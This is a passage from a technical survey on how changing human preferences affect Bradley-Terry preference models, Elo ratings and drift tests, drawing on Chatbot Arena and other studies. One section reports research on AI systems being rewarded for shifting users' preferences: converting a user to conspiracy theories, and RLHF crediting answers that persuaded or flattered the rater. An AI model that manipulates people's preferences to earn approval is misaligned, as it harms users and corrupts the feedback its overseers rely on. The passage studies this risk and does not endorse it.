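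Even methods that learn continuously fall behind when preferences change. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalized summaries of product reviews, simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Both methods it plotted lagged behind the change because feedback arrived only after each summary, and one recovered much less fully than the other.

Discounting older comparisons corrects little when the comparisons have not drifted. Chen and colleagues found no trend in the decisive Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, so discounting the older votes would make the ranking less precise and barely change what it estimates.

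### Whether the latest preferences are the right target

For the pair with a utility difference of 3 in the first period and −1 in the second, and equal numbers of labels from each, four candidates for the "right" answer give four different scores. The last two columns show how much log-likelihood is lost per label when each score is used to predict choices in a single period.

| Target | Score difference | Predicted win rate for A | Loss in first period | Loss in second period |
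|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 3 | 95.3% | 0 | 1.66 |
| Final preferences | −1 | 26.9% | 1.07 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 1 | 73.1% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Pooled fit | 0.45 | 61.1% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Only the final preferences put B first. The pooled fit predicts current choices worse than always predicting 50%, which would lose only 0.11 per label. The case for averaging over time rests on a different purpose, summarizing the whole period.

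The latest period does not always give the best predictions, though. The company will use its model after the last label arrives, so the model has to predict how people choose then. If A's win rate had been falling by two points a week and kept falling at that rate, the autumn figure of 40% would be ten points too high after five weeks. If tastes instead follow the seasons and A's win rate returns to 80% next spring, the autumn estimate will lose 0.335 per label in spring, compared with 0.092 for the pooled estimate of 60%. Averaged over a full year, the pooled estimate would lose about half as much as the autumn one.

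A company may also want to serve people well, which is different from predicting what they will choose. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants who answered repeated questions consistently tended to rely on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. The later answers are the better guide if these participants had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones are better if they were tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting for legitimate changes of mind and methods that tolerate noisy labels for random inconsistency, whereas an exponential discount treats every change as legitimate.

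Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for AI systems that act over many steps. The standards differ in which of a person's preferences are used to judge each action.

| Standard | Preferences that judge each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
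| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
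| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a justification for the choice |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Compromise standards can fail in more than one way. For instance, the natural shifts reward can still encourage influence that shifts people's preferences away from their natural course.

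Son and colleagues place their own method in this scheme as one that privileges present preferences during training. Once the model is released, those become initial preferences, because people will keep changing while the model stays the same. A company that believes the latest preferences should take priority therefore has to keep collecting labels and retraining.

Sticking to a person's initial preferences does not prevent a system from influencing that person either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and comes to hate it, but the system continues to encourage him because its actions are still evaluated by his original preferences.

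### When the system caused the change

So far the change in preferences has been treated as coming from outside, but the company's own chatbot may have accustomed people to short answers over the summer. The labels and every estimate made from them would be the same either way. But if the chatbot caused the change, a company that treats autumn preferences as the target would count its chatbot's influence as a success.

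Carroll and colleagues show how this creates an incentive to change people's preferences. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially hates. He rates the first one at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. Under real-time reward, the first two ratings cancel out and the third makes the total positive, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Under final reward, a system will convert him even if it can act only once, because the converted Bob approves. They regard ordinary RLHF for language models as similar to final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

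A one-off fit to an old file does not plan ahead in this way. The risk grows if the company repeatedly trains its chatbot on the newest labels. Short answers make people favour short answers, the next round of training makes the answers shorter still, and discounting speeds up the cycle by removing labels that predate it. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo such lock-in, because people whose preferences have changed may ask for more of the same. The pooled fit would respond more slowly, but only because it includes old labels.

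To separate the chatbot's influence from other change, the company needs to compare users' preferences with what they would have been without the chatbot, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. The company could randomly choose some people to go without the chatbot over the summer and ask them to compare A and B in autumn. Suppose this group prefers A 70% of the time, while users of the chatbot prefer it 40% of the time. Then the chatbot caused 30 points of the 40-point fall since spring, and the other 10 would have happened anyway. Under the natural shifts standard, the autumn target would be a score difference of 0.847, with A still ahead. Under the latest preferences of actual users, it would be −0.405, with B ahead.

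The experiment measures the influence but doesn't show whether it was bad. People use tutors and therapists partly in order to change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the same set of rewards can describe harmful manipulation in one story and welcome help in another. The chatbot may have taught its users to recognize padding, or it may have made them less patient with necessary detail. Either would produce the same 40%. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed their minds, and recommend also asking them for their reasons.

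## What labels reveal about drift, and how well fixed models predict

Drift matters in practice only if preferences change enough to worsen a fixed model's predictions. A model's loss on real labels includes both the error from drift and the ordinary randomness in the labels, so we need to separate the two.

### Three parts of the expected loss

Pukdee and colleagues split the loss into the entropy of the pooled labels and the misfit of the model. With dates, we can split the entropy again. If $v_t$ is, as before, the fraction of a pair's labels from period $t$, the fixed model's loss per label approaches

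$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} d(a,b)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_t v_t H(p_t)}_{\text{randomness}}+\underbrace{\sum_t v_t D(p_t\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{date information}}+\underbrace{D\big(\bar p\,\|\,\sigma(s_a-s_b)\big)}_{\text{misfit}}\Big].$$

Randomness is the loss that would remain if the model used the right probabilities for every period. Date information is how much a label's date improves the best possible prediction once the pair is known. Misfit is the distance between the fitted scores and the pooled labels. The table gives all three in nats per label.

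| Example | Randomness | Date information | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, differences of 3 and −1, equal shares | 0.387 | 0.282 | 0 |
| The company's two answers | 0.587 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Three answers with utilities 2, 0, −2, then −2, 0, 2, equal shares | 0.274 | 0.420 | 0 |
| The cycle among A, B and C | 0.233 | 0.457 | 0.002 |

In the first three rows, the fixed model matches the pooled labels perfectly, so all the harm from drift comes from the missing dates. In the cycle example, the pooled labels show a misfit, but the date information is about 260 times as large as the misfit.

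For small changes, the date information is roughly the variance of the win probability across periods, divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. If A's win rate fell from 52% to 47% between two equally large periods, the preferred answer would change, but a fixed model would lose only 0.00125 nats per label. Drift can therefore reverse a close ranking and barely affect average predictive accuracy.

### Tests without dates

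In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the earlier example, the pooled win rates were 60% for A over B and 80% for B over C. Their log-odds sum to 1.792, which implies that A beats C 86% of the time, but people chose A over C only 60% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test would detect this mismatch four times in five with about 170 labels spread evenly over the three pairs.

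*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests of this kind for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game, and discusses how to extend them to Bradley-Terry models. The basic statistic sums the squared gaps between each pair's average margin and the fitted difference, weighted by the number of comparisons. Ten options have 45 pairs but only nine free scores, so the model can fail in 36 independent ways. If the comparisons form a tree, with no closed loops, the scores match every pair's average margin exactly and the test has no power. The company's confounded file was a tree because it had only A–B labels from one period and B–C labels from the other.

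A file can also pass the test after extreme drift. In the third row of the table, every preference reverses, so every pair splits evenly and all the log-odds are zero.

A failed test is not evidence of drift, because groups with fixed but different preferences can produce the same pooled win rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* describes mixture models of such groups. If 60% of labelers had held the spring preferences all year and the other 40% had held the autumn ones, the pooled win rates would still have been 60%, 80% and 60%.

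We can learn more from undated labels if we make stronger assumptions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise win rates almost always uniquely determine a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry models over at least five options. The threshold is five because five options give 10 win rates to determine 9 unknowns (two sets of scores and one mixing share), while four options give only 6 win rates for 7 unknowns.

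The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the win rates exactly. The two sets of scores it recovers are also unlabeled, so the analyst would not know which set was more recent, or whether they belonged to two seasons or two groups of people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that there are exactly two types of preferences and that each type has a specified form.

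### Tests with dates

If the labels have dates, the company can fit one set of scores to the whole file and a separate set to each period, then compare the log-likelihoods. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from the separate fits. If a single Bradley-Terry model is right for all $T$ periods and $N$ options, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(T-1)(N-1)$ degrees of freedom.

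The test on the company's labels has one degree of freedom, so the usual threshold is 3.84. The statistic is about 2 × 2,000 × 0.0863 = 345. Even with only 46 labels, half from each season, the test would detect the change 80% of the time. Detecting a fall from 52% to 47% with the same reliability would take about 3,100 labels.

Splitting the data into many short periods makes the test less sensitive because each period adds parameters. With ten answers and twenty weeks, fitting each week separately adds 171 parameters. Letting each score change linearly over time would add only nine, but could miss a preference that changed and then changed back. Short periods may also contain too few comparisons to estimate finite scores, which is why Bong and colleagues smooth over time.

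A rejection means only that something changed with the date, which could be how often each pair was compared. Suppose two permanent groups of labelers, instead of two periods, had produced the cycle among A, B and C. If the company compared all pairs equally often in spring but made few A–C comparisons in autumn, its spring fit would put C first and its autumn fit would put A first, although nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each pair's win rate across periods avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a model.

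People may also ask different questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Russian prompts rose from 1% of Chatbot Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with poor Russian would have lost more often even if every voter had kept the same standards. A person's condition while labeling may also distort the labels, a possibility that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers. If labelers were more tired in autumn, for instance, the results of a dated test could look like a change in taste.

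Votes from the same week also tend to be correlated. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of their main trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points a month. If a test treats every vote as independent, one unusual week can look like drift.

### Elo ratings on eight datasets

Games provide large collections of comparisons in order of time. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, studied seven datasets from games and sports and one of 1.49 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 AI models. Their main subject was Elo, a rating system that originated in chess. Before each game, Elo predicts the first player's win probability $p$ from the two current ratings, using the Bradley-Terry formula. If $o$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a draw, the first player's rating then changes by

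$$\eta\,(o-p),$$

and the opponent's changes by the same amount in the other direction. With $\eta=0.1$, a player with an 80% chance gains 0.02 from a win and loses 0.08 from a defeat.

To test whether one fixed Bradley-Terry model could have produced the results, the researchers split each dataset at random. They fitted scores to one half, then added each player's score as an extra predictor in a Bradley-Terry model of the other half. If the model is right, these predictors should not help. The test rejected the model for six datasets but not for Chatbot Arena or the card game Hearthstone. With predictors that can represent cycles, it rejected the model for those two as well (p = 0.001 for the Arena).

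The six rejections are weaker evidence than their tiny p-values suggest. The difference between the two added scores cannot help, because it is already a combination of the model's parameters. Their sum cannot help either, because the researchers randomly swapped the order of the players. With large samples and exact fitting, adding the scores would therefore not improve the fit even if the Bradley-Terry model were badly wrong. The large test statistics may instead come from the difficulty of fitting thousands of players with few games each.

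Another version of the test uses each player's running Elo rating just before the game, so it can respond to changes in strength. With fast updates ($\eta=0.08$), it rejected the fixed model in all eight datasets. With slow updates ($\eta=0.01$), it did not reject it for StarCraft or the board game Renju. Changes in recent form could explain this difference, but so could anything else that depends on the order of the games. For Hearthstone, the extra predictors improved the fit by more than half a nat per game. Changing skill could hardly explain so large an improvement, since guessing 50% every time loses only 0.69 nats per game. The data came from a table of matchups between types of deck, so the order of the games is probably artificial.

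There is little direct evidence that skill changes. Tang and colleagues observe that head-to-head results in tennis can change dramatically, but do not measure by how much. They also recalculated chess Elo ratings with the games in 100 random orders, and the ratings from the true order were an outlier (p = 0.01). Changing skill could have caused this, but so could changes in who played whom. In seven of the eight datasets, including the Arena, strong players tended to meet strong opponents.

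The study then compared how well different systems predicted each game from the games before it. Glicko and TrueSkill resemble Elo but also track the uncertainty of each rating. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The pairwise method uses each pair's past win rate. The table shows the average loss in nats.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Best of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
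|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

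One of the three simple systems predicted best in every dataset except Hearthstone. Elo itself beat Elo2k in five of the eight.

On the Arena, all methods were within 0.002 nats of one another, even though the test rejected the Bradley-Terry model. These findings are compatible because a test on about 750,000 votes can detect a misfit of roughly 0.00001 nats per vote.

### Why simple ratings predict well

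Tang and colleagues explain Elo's success partly through online gradient descent, a method that adjusts a model slightly after each observation, in the direction that reduces the loss on it. Elo's update is exactly such a step. The theory compares the method with the best fixed scores that anyone could have chosen after seeing all the games:

$$\text{average loss} = \text{loss of the best fixed scores} + \text{regret}.$$

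With $N$ players and $T$ games, the average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This holds even if players' strengths change or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

The guarantee is too loose to explain the results by itself. With the paper's constants, it allows a regret of about 4.2 nats per game for Renju, which is six times the loss from guessing 50% every time, and about 0.2 nats per game for the Arena.

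The other part of their explanation is sparse data, for which the experiments are more convincing. The researchers simulated 100,000 games with win rates that did not follow a Bradley-Terry model. With 1,000 players, Elo predicted better than the richer systems, which had too few games to learn from. With only 100 players, the richer systems could catch up or overtake it. When the researchers made strengths change gradually and matched players with similar ratings, Elo still did reasonably well, while Elo2k became much worse. In the real data, Elo2k did better than Elo when the Go dataset was limited to players with at least 5,000 games. The Arena has plenty of votes per model, but Elo2k's extra flexibility added little there, since its best fit in hindsight was barely better than the best Bradley-Terry fit.

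The same trade-off applies to splitting a file by period. As a rough rule, each parameter estimated from $n$ labels adds $1/(2n)$ nats to the loss on a new label. Suppose a company compares 1,000 answers ten times each, which takes 5,000 labels. A second set of scores then adds about 0.1 nats per label to the loss, slightly more than the 0.086 nats of date information in the example with two answers. With 100 comparisons per answer, the increase falls to 0.01 nats, and separate fits are worthwhile.

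### A running rating compared with one pooled fit

Elo's results do not show that a single fit to an old file predicts well, because Elo keeps learning from new games. If the company had used Elo with $\eta=0.1$ and its spring rating had matched the 80% preference for A, the rating would typically have switched to B after about 30 autumn labels. The pooled fit needed 3,000. The running rating would fluctuate around the correct difference with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which costs roughly 0.012 nats per label. The pooled fit to equal numbers of spring and autumn labels loses 0.081 on every autumn label. (In their experiments, Tang and colleagues reduced $\eta$ over time, which makes a rating steadier but slower to respond.)

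The regret guarantee does not support the pooled fit either. It ensures only that Elo will not do much worse than the best fixed scores, and those scores may predict badly.

A model can also accurately predict the games that take place and still rank the players wrongly. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players whose strengths never change. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. The only games are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 5 against 3. The Bradley-Terry fit matches all four win rates exactly, yet it gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2. These games form a tree, so no test of fit could detect the error.

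### Measured drift in real preference labels

Few studies have measured drift in real preference labels, and the best evidence comes from a public leaderboard rather than the data companies use to train reward models. Chen and colleagues analyzed decisive Arena votes from 2024 and found, at 95% confidence, that the stronger model's share rose or fell by at most 1.9 percentage points over 7.4 months. If the share in every pair changed steadily by 1.9 points, each vote would carry less than 0.0001 nats of information about its date, so drift of this kind barely affects predictions of which model wins. The drop in 2023 matters little here because that year supplied only 8% of the votes on unchanged models.

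Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the average could hide changes in opposite directions. If half the pairs had moved steadily by 20 points one way and half by 20 points the other, the average would have stayed flat, and the date information would have been about 0.0075 nats.

The rise in votes that rejected both answers was much larger, and Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations for it. Controlling for prompt content and conversation length reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Looking only at trends between changes to the website's code reduced it to 1.03. When the same voter, identified by network address, judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month.

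The researchers also used unchanged models as a reference. For 18 frequently judged models, rejections in each model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted the monthly changes in pairs without that model, the average rise was only 0.19 points. A company could make a similar correction by including some of the same pairs of answers in every batch of labels.

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues followed individuals. For participants whose repeated answers and fitted models were both unstable, a neural Bradley-Terry model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for participants who were stable in both respects. This gap may not be due to drift, since random answers are also hard to predict. Better evidence of drift comes from models trained on one session and tested on later ones. For the unstable group, errors increased with the number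 of questions since training in three of four cases, and the fourth was borderline (p = 0.06).

Much of the inconsistency in people's ratings may be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined about 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had given different ratings to the same answer. It attributed 57% of them to the lack of any real opinion, for example about a reply to "Hello". In another 32%, people seemed to form their opinions on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Only one case (2%) looked like a genuine change of preference. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

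Repeated questions can separate randomness from drift. Suppose a person chooses A with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in another, and answers independently each time. Two answers from session $t$ disagree with probability $2p_t(1-p_t)$, while answers from different sessions disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within sessions from the disagreement between them leaves

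$$(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

If every labeler at the company had changed from 80% to 40%, two answers from the same season would disagree 40% of the time on average, and two answers from different seasons would disagree 56% of the time. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the 0.4 change. Because the change is squared, opposite changes in different people add up instead of cancelling.

The kidney study asked each repeated question twice in every session, so its data can be used to compare disagreement within sessions to disagreement between them, although the reported 6% to 20% combines the two. To make the same comparison, the company would have to invite the same labelers back in autumn. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers within a session, disagreement within sessions will be too low and the drift will look too large. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the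 order of the patients' features and which patient appeared on the left.
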